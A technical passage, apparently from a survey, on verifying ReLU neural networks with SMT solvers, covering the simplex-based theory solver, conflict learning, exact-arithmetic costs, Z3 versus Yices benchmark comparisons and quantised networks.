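Adding these up gives h₁ + h₂ − y < 0. Since y = h₁ + h₂, this reduces to 0 < 0, a contradiction. In larger conflicts, the solver first multiplies each inequality by a positive number read off the row. Anyone can check such a conflict by doing the arithmetic, without repeating the search.

Dutertre and de Moura prove that these explanations are minimal, so removing any one of the inequalities removes the contradiction. They had seen dramatic improvements from minimal explanations when comparing two earlier SRI solvers with a predecessor that lacked them. A minimal explanation is not necessarily the shortest, because the same assumptions may contain another, smaller conflict.

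### The four phase combinations

Two ReLUs have four phase combinations, and each leads to a conflict with y > 1:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Conflict | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | h₁ = x and h₂ = −x give y = 0 | ¬c ∨ ¬e |
| active | inactive | h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and x ≤ 1 give y ≤ 1 | ¬c ∨ ¬f |
| inactive | active | h₁ = 0, h₂ = −x and x ≥ −1 give y ≤ 1 | ¬d ∨ ¬e |
| inactive | inactive | x < 0 and x > 0 | a ∨ b |

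The clauses leave out y > 1 and the limits on x because those hold in every case. The solver finds the last conflict without pivoting because it only has to compare two bounds on x.

A solver does not necessarily visit all four combinations. One possible run goes like this:

1. The engine guesses that a is true, so c follows. It then guesses that b is true, so e follows. The theory solver finds the first conflict in the table, and the engine learns ¬c ∨ ¬e.
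2. The engine undoes the second guess. Since c is still true, e must be false, which makes b false and f true. The theory solver finds the second conflict. The values of e, b and f all followed from c, so the engine traces the conflict back to c alone and learns ¬c.
3. No guesses remain. Since c is false, a must be false too, so x < 0 and h₁ = 0. The theory solver reports that x < 0 implies x ≤ 0, so b is true and e follows. This produces the third conflict, and the answer is unsat.

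The clause learned in step 2 excludes both combinations in which the first ReLU is active. The engine never tries the fourth combination, because the theory solver derives b before the engine can guess that b is false.

The query y ≥ 0.5 also starts with a conflict when both ReLUs are active. But when the second ReLU is inactive, the two pivots bring x to 0.5, which is within its bounds, so the solver returns sat with x = 0.5 as the counterexample.

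### Why this version of simplex became standard

A search may backtrack very many times. Earlier simplex-based SMT solvers added a row to the tableau for each new assumption and removed it when backtracking, which sometimes required more pivots. Dutertre and de Moura's version keeps the rows permanently and backtracks by restoring the old bounds and the values from the last successful check.

Dutertre and de Moura also tested how much effort a solver should spend on deriving consequences. In Simplics, an earlier SRI solver, they compared no derivation, an incomplete kind that takes little computation, and a complete kind that needs pivots. The incomplete kind was clearly the best. Their new solver uses two forms of it. One compares bounds on the same variable, as in step 3 of the run above, and the other calculates new bounds for a basic variable from the bounds on the other variables in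 its row.

A prototype solved 1,281 of 1,343 problems from the SMT-LIB library, with a limit of one hour per problem. The version of Yices that entered the 2005 solver competition solved 1,114. The prototype took 267,198 seconds in total, compared with 702,129 for that version of Yices. None of the problems involved neural networks.

The design then spread to nearly every leading SMT solver, including Yices and Z3, according to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*. It is still in use. SRI International's *yices2 documentation* links to a paper on the simplex-based solver that Yices uses, and *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes primo, a new solver for linear real arithmetic that builds on the same method.

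### Too many phase combinations

Z3 and Yices treat a ReLU as an ordinary disjunction. The formula does not record that the two disjuncts belong to one function, or that the neurons are arranged in layers.

Most of the 2³⁰⁰ phase combinations of an ACAS Xu network, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, are impossible. Each of the 50 ReLUs in the first layer changes phase along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty such boundaries divide the space into at most

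C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

regions, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k boundaries out of 50. Fifty independent choices would give 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Within each region, the next layer is again a set of 50 flat boundaries, so the same limit applies to every further layer. All six layers together allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ combinations, ignoring inputs for which some weighted sum is exactly 0.

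This is still far too many to try one by one, although a query about a small input region probably involves far fewer. The solver also has no list of the possible combinations, so it has to rule out the impossible ones by finding conflicts, either one combination at a time or in groups.

### Weak bounds before the phases are fixed

Finding conflicts early is difficult because the linear part of the formula contains little information about an undecided ReLU. In the absolute-value network, h₁ and h₂ have no bounds before the first decision. The simplex procedure can therefore satisfy y > 1 with x = 0 and h₁ = 2, a combination the network cannot produce. The clauses connect x to h₁, but the simplex procedure does not use them.

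The problem gets worse in deeper networks. A neuron in the third layer takes a weighted sum of all the neurons in the second layer. If one of these has no bounds, neither does the sum, and the solver cannot rule out either phase. Guessing the phase of a late neuron first is therefore unlikely to produce a quick conflict, but the formula contains no instruction to start with the early layers.

Users can help by adding inequalities that every ReLU satisfies. Two of them are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u, a third is

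h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

which is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the absolute-value network, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. These add up to y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. With these two inequalities, the theory solver can answer unsat without a single guess. They do not change the answer, since every run of the network satisfies them anyway.

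In this example the line gives the exact maximum of y, which is unusual. On larger networks, the limits l and u are often too wide to help much. Suppose a neuron has 50 inputs between 0 and 1, half with weight 0.5 and half with weight −0.5. Based on these ranges alone, its weighted sum lies between −12.5 and 12.5. The true range may be much narrower, because the inputs depend on one another and this calculation doesn't account for that.

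### What learning saves

A learned clause that contains k phases rules out one in every 2ᵏ combinations, so shorter clauses rule out more. Suppose one neuron has the weighted sum x and another has x + 1. If the first is active, so is the second. The solver can learn this from a single conflict, and the two-phase clause rules out a quarter of all combinations.

A long clause rules out very little of the search space. If a conflict depends on 100 phases, the clause excludes only one of their 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. The solver may then change one of those phases and run into almost the same conflict again.

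Fully connected networks probably produce many long clauses. The equation for an ACAS Xu output contains all 50 neurons of the last hidden layer, and each of those depends on the 50 neurons before it. A conflict with a bound on the output is therefore likely to involve most of the phases fixed so far. This is inferred from the structure of the equations, since the papers on the two solvers do not measure conflicts on neural networks. Small input regions should help, because many ReLUs then keep the same phase throughout the region and the solver does not have to guess it.

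Z3's arithmetic solver depends particularly on good conflicts because it splits cases early and relies on the clauses learned from them to block bad splits. Mixed-integer solvers usually do more analysis at each branch and create fewer branches.

### The cost of exact fractions

The theory solver must repeat its check after many of the engine's guesses, so the time each pivot takes also matters. Z3 calculates with integers and fractions of unlimited size, which Bjørner and colleagues justify on the grounds that this avoids rounding errors. Dutertre and de Moura's method also uses rational numbers throughout.

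Pivots make these fractions longer. Take two rows whose coefficients all have powers of 2 as denominators, as the weights of a trained network do:

- p = (3/8)r + (5/16)t
- q = (7/8)r + (1/4)t

Swapping p and r gives r = (8/3)p − (5/6)t, and substituting this into the second row gives q = (7/3)p − (23/48)t. The second row's coefficients now have denominators of 3 and 48, so floating-point numbers can no longer represent them exactly.

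By Cramer's rule, each coefficient after k variable swaps is a ratio of two determinants with at most k rows. A 32-bit floating-point weight has 24 significant bits, so in the worst case the numerator and denominator each have more than 1,000 bits after 50 swaps. An ordinary processor can add or multiply 64-bit numbers in one instruction, but it needs many instructions for numbers of this size.

*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes the rational approach as very inefficient when a solver does much of its work with long fractions, but calls such cases rare for SMT problems in general. They may well be more common for neural networks, because nearly every weight in a trained network is a long fraction from the start, whereas problems from software verification often contain small coefficients such as 1 and −1.

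Networks also produce long tableau rows. An ACAS Xu query needs about 600 equations, two for each ReLU, with one for the weighted sum z and one for the slack variable h − z. The nonbasic variables are initially the 5 inputs and the 300 values h. Since most neurons have 50 predecessors, about 26,000 of the roughly 185,000 possible entries in the tableau are non-zero. Bjørner and colleagues warn that pivots can fill in a mostly empty tableau, which here would mean seven times as many non-zero entries. One countermeasure, reported in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, is to prefer pivots that substitute a short row into as few other rows as possible.

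One possible remedy is to do most of the computation in fast floating-point arithmetic. The 2016 survey explains that the solver can run simplex with rounded numbers and keep only the final division into basic and nonbasic variables. It then recalculates the tableau for that division exactly, so rounding cannot lead to a wrong answer. Z3's developers built a floating-point version but could not make it backtrack efficiently enough to be practical.

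The number of pivots can be a problem too. Simplex takes exponential time in the worst case, although it usually performs well in practice, according to *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure* (2009). *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* adds that Dutertre and de Moura's version converges slowly on some problems because it repairs one variable at a time without regard to the others. It proposes an alternative that reduces the total amount by which all variables violate their bounds. This alternative performed as well as their version or better on a broad set of benchmarks.

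### How the two designs differ

Z3 and Yices have the same basic design. Dutertre points out that Yices 1 introduced several of the main components that Z3 and other solvers now use, including this simplex procedure. The documented differences are mostly in what each solver has added to this design.

Yices 2 stores the formulas it will check in a "context", which the user can configure for a particular kind of problem. If a query uses only linear real arithmetic, Yices can connect the arithmetic solver directly to the Boolean engine. If a query mixes theories, Yices also uses a solver for uninterpreted functions (function symbols without a fixed meaning) and checks that the solvers agree on which variables are equal.

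Z3 has more engines than Yices. Bjørner and Nachmanson's *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* describes two complete CDCL(T) engines in Z3. The older one combines all the theories. The newer one has a more modern Boolean engine, but when the paper was written it handled mainly bit-vector problems and constraints on sums of Boolean variables, and its developers were extending it to the rest. Z3 also has engines that bypass CDCL(T), for example for polynomials.

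**Arithmetic.** Besides simplex, Yices 2 has two special solvers for difference logic, in which every inequality has the form x − y ≤ k. Z3 has engines for this form and for the slightly more general form ±x ± y ≤ k. A neuron's weighted sum fits neither form, so network queries go to the general solvers.

Z3's developers have written a new general arithmetic solver to replace the original. It first looks for a solution in rational numbers, then adjusts it if some variables must be integers, and finally handles products of variables. Bjørner and Nachmanson report that it outperforms the old solver on the main SMT-LIB benchmarks for integer problems. A ReLU network over the real numbers needs only the first stage, which still uses the 2006 method.

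Both solvers simplify the formula before the search. Dutertre and de Moura's method eliminates every variable that never receives a bound, such as a network output that the property does not mention. Yices 2.2 added a step that detects symmetries, but Dutertre reports a benefit only for formulas with uninterpreted functions.

Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* mention many simplification steps. One of them, `solve-eqs`, solves an equation for a variable and substitutes the result everywhere else, and version 5.0 can restrict it to linear substitutions. Another, `blast-term-ite`, expands if-then-else expressions, a common way to write a ReLU.

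According to *Yices2 description* (2014), Yices supported all the standard SMT-LIB logics without quantifiers or non-linear arithmetic, but could not yet produce proofs or list the assertions responsible for an unsat answer. Z3 also supports quantifiers and more data types, including strings and sequences, but ReLU queries do not need these features.

Both solvers support incremental use through `push` and `pop`. Yices can also run several contexts that share the same stored expressions, and it can save a solution as a separate object that remains available after the context changes. How much work carries over between properties depends on the learned clauses, which remain valid for the next property if they follow from the network alone but not if they depend on y > 1.

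**Parallel solving.** Z3 can use several processor threads through its `smt.threads` option. Since version 4.15.4, the threads have shared one search tree. Version 4.15.5 added a thread that looks for solutions by making random local changes, and since version 5.0 the threads have also shared facts they find to be true in every solution. Slides by Bjørner also list a "cube and conquer" mode, which divides a problem into many cases and distributes them.

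Dutertre's 2014 paper does not describe a parallel mode for Yices. With either solver, a user can split the problem by hand by fixing the phases of a few ReLUs, then run the resulting queries in parallel. Three ReLUs have eight combinations of phases, which give eight queries, and the property holds if all eight return unsat.

### What the differences might mean for networks

The descriptions of the two solvers do not include tests on neural networks, so any link between these features and performance on networks is a guess. Yices connects arithmetic directly to its Boolean engine, which may make each check take less computation, since a network query over the reals needs no other theory. Z3's additional theories and integer methods probably have little effect on such queries.

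Z3's preprocessing could speed up solving or slow it down. Substituting one equation into another reduces the number of variables, but it can also produce longer rows, which make pivots slower. The cases of a ReLU are independent, so they can be searched in parallel. But if the number of cases doubles with each ReLU, even a perfect division of the work among 64 threads only offsets six additional ReLUs.

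The two solvers can also differ considerably in speed on a single query by chance, because a lucky early guess can lead one of them directly to a counterexample.

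## Z3 and Yices compared on ReLU networks over the real numbers

The designs of Z3 and Yices give little reason to expect either to be clearly better on ReLU networks, and few researchers have run both solvers on the same queries. Two studies that did so over the real numbers, from 2017 and 2023, together cover 38 queries on seven networks. Yices solved 28 of these queries and Z3 solved 26. Z3 was usually faster at proving that no counterexample exists, but each solver timed out on a query that the other finished within seconds.

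### The first comparisons

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella began using SMT solvers on neural networks in 2010, with a network of three hidden neurons and sigmoid activations. Their tool, NeVer, combined an abstraction-based method with the SMT solver HySAT, according to *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), by Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina.

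A year later, *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2011) compared several solvers on multi-layer perceptrons, which are ordinary fully connected networks. The formulas were linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", like those for ReLU networks. Pulina and Tacchella found that these formulas were hard for the best solvers of the time, which limited what anyone could verify in practice.

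Their bibliography includes papers on HySAT, MathSAT 4, CVC3 and the simplex method used in Yices, but none on Z3, so they probably tested only those four solvers. If they did leave Z3 out, they missed a leading solver, because Z3 won the linear real arithmetic division of SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, that same year, 2011 (SMT-COMP, *QF_UFLRA (Main Track)*, 2012).

*Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012) followed with a more extensive evaluation. The solvers handled no more than about 20 hidden neurons when given the whole network as one formula. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, describes later research as an effort to scale up from these early results on shallow networks, which have few hidden layers.

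The early results are only loosely comparable with later ones. If the 2011 and 2012 networks used sigmoids, as the 2010 network did, the linear formulas could only approximate them. Both solvers have also changed a great deal since then.

### Eight queries on ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer problems. They arbitrarily picked two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and wrote eight queries, each testing whether a particular output can reach a given constant. All eight had solutions. Each solver had four hours per query.

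| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | |
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Yices therefore did better than Z3 on only two queries, which were probably among the easiest. MathSAT solved the same two, and Gurobi solved both in a second. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out otherwise.

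Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' poor results on exact arithmetic and the lack of built-in support for ReLUs. Gurobi, which uses fast rounded arithmetic but has the same difficulty with ReLU case splits, still failed on five queries. Faster arithmetic might have let the SMT solvers solve one or two more queries, but the case splits were probably the larger obstacle.

This comparison's main weakness is that it contains no unsat query, so its eight queries provide little evidence of how Z3 and Yices would compare at proving that no suitable input exists. For a condition as simple as "this output is at least c", a program that repeatedly adjusts the input to raise the output might find a suitable input without any solver. The results do show that in 2017 Z3 could not handle networks of 300 ReLUs, even on fairly simple searches.

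The developers of Reluplex, the winning solver, ran the comparison and chose the encodings for the other solvers. They had no stake in how the SMT solvers ranked against each other, so the comparison is a more reliable guide to that ranking than to the gap between Reluplex and the SMT solvers.

### Thirty queries about an electric motor

Guidotti and colleagues wanted to know how much off-the-shelf SMT solvers had improved. They wrote that the last comparison on neural networks was more than ten years old, a claim that overlooks the eight queries of Katz and colleagues. They tested Z3, Yices, MathSAT and cvc5, the successor of CVC4, on a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory, using default settings and a limit of one hour per query.

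The five ReLU networks were trained on 185 hours of sensor recordings from an electric motor on a test bench. They predict the motor's torque and the temperatures of two of its parts from nine measurements, such as voltages, currents and the coolant temperature. They have one or two hidden layers, 16 to 64 ReLUs and no biases. Their layer sizes imply 192 to 848 weights, so even the largest is far smaller than an ACAS Xu network.

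Every query tested local robustness, meaning whether a change of at most ε in each coordinate of a reference input could change any output by δ or more. Guidotti and colleagues used three values of ε (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two of the tolerance δ (0.1 and 1), giving six queries per network and 30 in total.

MathSAT and cvc5 each solved 29 queries, and Z3 and Yices each solved 26. All 15 queries with δ = 0.1 were sat. Of the 15 with δ = 1, 14 were unsat, and none of the four solvers solved the other one.

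Yices was the fastest of the four solvers on every sat query, taking 0.02 to 0.08 seconds compared with 0.04 to 0.18 seconds for Z3. Starting the program and reading the formula may take up most of such short runs, so these times are weak evidence that Yices searches better.

The solvers differ more clearly on the queries with δ = 1. The times below are in seconds, and "16 + 8" means a layer of 16 ReLUs followed by a layer of 8.

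| ReLUs | ε | Z3 | Yices | MathSAT | cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.1 | timeout | 7.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 0.1 | timeout | timeout | 183 | 254 |
| 16 + 8 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 16 + 8 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
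| 16 + 8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 32 + 16 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 541 | 0.18 | 12 |
| 32 + 16 | 0.01 | 1.5 | timeout | 20 | 31 |
| 32 + 16 | 0.1 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| 64 | 0.1 | timeout | timeout | 2,891 | 2,923 |

Z3 and Yices both solved ten of these queries, and Z3 was faster on eight of them. Each solver also finished one query that the other did not, so Z3 did better on nine queries and Yices on three. If the solvers were equally likely to do better on each query, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven. That estimate assumes the queries are independent, but they are not, because each network is used in three of them.

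On the network with 32 + 16 ReLUs and the smallest region, Z3 took half a second and Yices took nine minutes. This query should be easy, because few ReLUs can change phase when no input moves by more than 0.001. Yices probably did not determine in advance which phases were fixed.

The other surprise is Z3's timeout on the smallest network. Sixteen ReLUs have 65,536 phase combinations. Each output can be too high or too low, which gives six ways to break the property, so a program that tried every case would need to solve about 110 small linear problems per second to finish within the hour. That seems feasible on a modern computer. Z3 also needed only 1.1 seconds for the network with 16 + 8 ReLUs and the same ε, so network size does not explain the timeout. Z3 may have made an unlucky series of guesses. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether it did, but Guidotti and colleagues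 give only one time per query.

They conclude that queries with larger ε and δ were generally harder. The table fits this conclusion for ε but cannot support it for δ, because every solved query with the smaller tolerance was sat and every solved query with the larger one was unsat. The queries with the larger tolerance may have been harder only because they required proving that no counterexample exists rather than finding one. For a fixed network and region, a larger tolerance should, if anything, make a proof easier, since the solver has less to exclude.

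The study also did not settle whether depth or width matters more. All four solvers timed out on the network with 32 + 16 ReLUs at ε = 0.1, whereas MathSAT and cvc5 solved the corresponding query for a single layer of 64. But a single layer of 32 was harder for both solvers than 16 + 8.

### How the score changes the winner

Guidotti and colleagues rank the solvers by the number of queries solved: MathSAT, cvc5, Z3, Yices. MathSAT comes first because it also solved some queries with sigmoid activations, which Z3 and Yices could not accept. But Z3 and Yices each solved 26 queries, so they are tied by this measure.

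Other measures give different orders. The figures below follow from the published times for the 30 ReLU queries.

| Measure | Z3 | Yices | MathSAT | cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within one hour | 26 | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Solved within 24 seconds | 26 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Queries on which it was fastest | 3 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Total time on solved queries | 7 s | 558 s | 3,738 s | 3,290 s |
| Average time, with each timeout counted as two hours | 960 s | 979 s | 365 s | 350 s |

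Z3 is 80 times as fast as Yices by total time on solved queries. Nearly all of this difference comes from one query, which took Yices nine minutes. Without that query, the totals are about 6 seconds for Z3 and 16 seconds for Yices.

This measure also penalizes solvers for finishing difficult queries, because a solver could improve its total by stopping early. MathSAT and cvc5 score very poorly on it, but each spent most of its time on one proof, for the layer of 64 ReLUs, that Z3 and Yices never completed.

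The last measure in the table, usually called PAR-2, corrects for this by counting each timeout as twice the time limit. Z3 is ahead of Yices by only 2 percent on this measure. Both had four timeouts, which add 28,800 seconds to each total, so other differences have very little effect. The result also depends on the time limit, since a longer limit would make each timeout count for more.

Yices was fastest on the most queries, mainly because of the sat queries that took less than a tenth of a second. MathSAT ties for first place with a one-hour time limit but comes last with a 24-second limit.

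It makes sense to report sat and unsat queries separately. Someone looking for errors in a network cares about the time to the first counterexample, and both solvers found one almost immediately on the sat queries. Someone who needs a proof needs to know how many unsat queries a solver finishes in the time available. Z3 and Yices each finished 11 of the 15 queries with δ = 1 within an hour, but Z3 took less than two seconds for each of its 11.

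### Why every query with a tolerance of 0.1 was sat

The 15 sat answers are suspicious because they mean that, in every network, changing each input by no more than 0.001 can put some output at least 0.1 away from its reference value. Guidotti and colleagues scaled all data to between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1, so 0.1 is a considerable error.

For an output to change this much within such a small region, the absolute values of its slopes with respect to the nine inputs would have to add up to at least 100. If the slopes stayed that steep and kept their signs, changing each input by 0.1 could move the output by 10. But for four of the five networks, the solvers proved that every output stays less than 1 from its reference value in that larger region. Each network would have to be extremely steep right at the chosen input, which is implausible for small networks that predict the motor's behaviour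 accurately.

More likely, the reference values in the queries differ from the networks' actual outputs, so the reference input would violate the property even unchanged. If at least one reference value was off by more than 0.1 in every case, but none was off by as much as 1, a tolerance of 0.1 would always give sat and a tolerance of 1 would normally give unsat, which matches the results. A mistake in translating the networks into SMT-LIB could also produce this pattern.

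The running times are consistent with this explanation. On the layer of 64 ReLUs, Z3 took 0.09 seconds and Yices 0.04 seconds for each of the three regions. If the solvers had to search for a rare bad input, their times would probably vary between regions of such different sizes.

The reference values could be wrong if the queries used the measured values from the data set instead of the networks' predictions. An error of 0.1 would be unusual, though, because the networks' typical error on the test data, taken as the square root of the published mean squared error, was between 0.014 and 0.017. It could still happen if the chosen input was an outlier for all five networks.

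The article's sample query may also point to an error in the generator. The query uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, so the allowed band for each output should be 0.2 wide. The first output's band runs from 0.1 to 0.3, as expected, but the last output's runs from 0.4 to 0.7, which is 0.3 wide. A program that correctly added and subtracted δ could not have produced that band, though the sample may just be a simplified illustration.

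The article also contains a logical slip, but this one cannot explain the results. Its formula for a violation connects the input condition to a large change in the output with "implies" instead of "and". Any input outside the region would satisfy the printed formula, so every query would be sat. The sample query joins the conditions correctly, and the 14 unsat answers confirm that the solvers did not receive the printed formula.

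Guidotti and colleagues have published the code that generates the queries, so others can check the explanation just by running each network once on its reference input and comparing the result with the reference output in the query. If the two outputs differ by 0.1 or more, the 15 sat queries required no search, and Yices's perfect record on them measures little more than its startup time.

Even if the reference values are right, the 15 answers contain less information than 15 independent answers would. A counterexample within 0.001 of an input is also within 0.01 and 0.1 of it, so if the queries for a network share one reference input, the sat answer for the smallest region implies sat for the other two. For the network with 64 ReLUs, MathSAT found a counterexample in the smallest region in less than 0.1 seconds but took 536 seconds in the largest, which contains the same counterexample.

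The proofs also have limited practical value. A tolerance of 1 is either half or all of the range of the scaled data, so a guarantee that a predicted temperature is not wrong by that much would be of little use to most engineers. Although no solver in this study proved a useful robustness property, the 14 unsat queries are still a reasonable test of speed.

### Standings in the solver competition

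Published comparisons of network verifiers now focus on dedicated programs, some of which continue the SMT approach. NeuralSAT, which took part in the 2026 neural network competition, uses the same DPLL(T) framework as Z3 but replaces the theory solver with an abstraction-based one, according to Ladner and colleagues. It also calls Gurobi for linear programs. SMT-COMP is a better source of recent evidence on general SMT solvers, although its problems come from many fields.

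SMT-COMP groups its problems by theory and publishes several rankings for each group: overall, for sat and unsat answers separately, and for problems solved within 24 seconds. The normal limit is 20 minutes per problem. These were the top two solvers in several groups in 2025:

| Theory | Problems | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic, sat problems only | 606 | Yices, 591 | OpenSMT, 590 |
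| Linear real arithmetic, parallel solvers | 62 | SMTS, 22 | Yices, 13 |
| Linear real arithmetic with uninterpreted functions | 541 | Yices, 539 | cvc5, 538 |
| Linear integer arithmetic with uninterpreted functions | 300 | SMTInterpol, 286 | Yices, 283 |
| Linear arithmetic with equality | 1,936 | SMTInterpol, 1,798 | cvc5, 1,795 |
| Non-linear arithmetic with equality | 631 | Yices, 450 | cvc5, 381 |

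The first row is closest to the formulas for ReLU networks. Solvers in this track must return a solution that the organisers can check, so the track contains no unsat problems. According to SMT-COMP's *QF_LinearRealArith (Model Validation Track)* (2025), Yices won by one problem but used only 11,946 seconds of processor time, compared with 20,671 for OpenSMT.

The order was different a year earlier. In SMT-COMP's *QF_LinearRealArith (Model Validation Track)* (2024), OpenSMT solved 590 of 603 problems and Yices solved 581. Yices used less than a third of OpenSMT's processor time and won the 24-second ranking. A user in 2024 would have preferred Yices for a short time limit and OpenSMT if they could allow 20 minutes per problem.

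Dutertre's 2014 description of Yices mentions no parallel mode, but the parallel results in SMT-COMP (2025) show that Yices now has one. It used 127 times as much processor time as elapsed time, so it must have kept well over a hundred processor cores busy. Even so, it solved only 13 of the 62 problems, four of them unsat, while SMTS solved 22, nine of them unsat.

Success on sat and unsat problems can differ in the other groups too. Yices won every ranking in SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), but in SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), it came first overall by a wide margin while cvc5 proved more problems unsat, 85 against 74. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), SMTInterpol won overall, but Yices led on unsat problems and within 24 seconds. SMTInterpol also won SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality_LinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025)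 overall, while OpenSMT won the unsat ranking.

Z3 is not in the top two in any of these groups, but the rankings include only solvers that someone entered, so its absence does not show that it would have lost to Yices. Older editions list Z3 as a non-competing entry, which allows a direct comparison.

In 2018, SMT-COMP tested solvers on ten long sequences of related linear problems, sent one after another as a program would send them. This resembles checking many properties of one network. Yices answered 912 queries correctly and Z3 answered 726, according to SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Application Track)* (2018). Z3's total time shows that it reached the 40-minute limit on all ten sequences. MathSAT answered 955, but it and Z3 were outside the competition, so Yices was the official winner.

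The two solvers performed almost equally in a smaller test that year, SMT-COMP's *QF_LIRA (Main Track)*, which mixes integers and real numbers. Both solved six of the seven problems, Z3 in 181 seconds and Yices in 192. These results are for Z3 4.7.1 and versions of Yices from the same period, so they may not hold for current releases.

### Why these rankings may not apply to networks

In the 2025 competition, Yices solved 97.5 percent of the sat problems in linear real arithmetic, each within 20 minutes. An earlier version solved two of eight sat queries on the ACAS Xu networks, in up to four hours each. Yices has improved since 2017, but the difference suggests that most competition problems lack the long fractions and dense equations of a network.

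The competition's tables also combine the results for all the problems in a group. Even if some of those problems came from neural networks, readers could not tell from a solver's total how it performed on them.

Guidotti and colleagues chose their solvers partly from the SMT-COMP 2022 standings, where cvc5 had won the division for non-linear real arithmetic and MathSAT had placed only modestly. On the ReLU queries, MathSAT solved as many as cvc5 and was faster on most of them. The standings did not predict this result, but a non-linear ranking is a poor guide to ReLU queries, which are linear.

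The ranking of Z3 and Yices can depend on the SMT theory used, even for similar networks. *QNNVerifier* (2021) reports that Yices was considerably faster than Z3 on quantised networks, and that Z3 failed to complete most runs.

Results on a single formula can also differ greatly from the average. SMT-LIB keeps past competition results for each problem in its library. On one sat problem in 2010, a prototype of Yices 2 took 805 seconds and Z3 took 9. A year earlier, they had taken 443 and 3 seconds on the same problem, so the gap was not limited to one run. It is about as large as the difference in total time between Z3 and Yices on the motor networks, and neither is good evidence of which solver is better overall.

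For a particular network, running both solvers on a sample of the actual queries is therefore safer than choosing by reputation. Both read SMT-LIB, so this takes little extra work. Another option is to run both in parallel on every query and stop when either finishes. This would have solved 27 of the 30 motor queries, one more than either solver alone, and each of the 27 would have taken at most eight seconds. The other three, all at ε = 0.1 on networks with 32 or more ReLUs, would still have timed out.

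## Quantised and floating-point networks as bit-vector formulas

The queries in the previous sections treat a ReLU network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. The rounding is coarsest in quantised networks. To save power and memory, engineers convert the weights and activations of a trained network from 32-bit floating-point numbers to small integers, often 8 bits wide. A property proved for the real-valued function may not hold for the quantised network.

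### A property that holds only over the reals

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example with two ReLUs:

f(a, b) = ReLU(2a − 3b) + ReLU(a + 4b)

The property requires the output to be at least 2.7. At a = 0.749 and b = 0.498, the two ReLUs return 0.004 and 2.741, so the output is 2.745 and the property holds.

Now suppose the device keeps only six binary digits after the point, so that every number is a multiple of 1/64. Truncation turns the inputs into 47/64 and 31/64. The first ReLU returns (94 − 93)/64 = 1/64 and the second returns (47 + 124)/64 = 171/64. The output is 172/64 = 2.6875, which violates the property. (Sena and colleagues print 2.6867, probably a slip.)

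A device that rounds to the nearest multiple of 1/64 would instead start from 48/64 and 32/64. Its output would be 2.75, and the property would hold again. A formula for a quantised network therefore has to reproduce the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

### How often real-valued results carry over

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) measures the gap on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Giacobbe and colleagues checked local robustness over the reals with Reluplex, then checked the quantised versions exactly with the SMT solver Boolector. All checks finished for 244 images. In this table, "vulnerable" means a counterexample exists.

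| Bits | Robust over the reals, vulnerable when quantised | Vulnerable over the reals, robust when quantised | Median time of the exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

The real-valued result was wrong for only two images at 10 bits, but for more than a quarter of the images at 6 bits. Most of the 6-bit errors probably have little to do with attacks, because the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6 percent of the images without any perturbation, compared with 5.3 percent for the real-valued network. Exact checks are fastest at low precision, where they are most needed.

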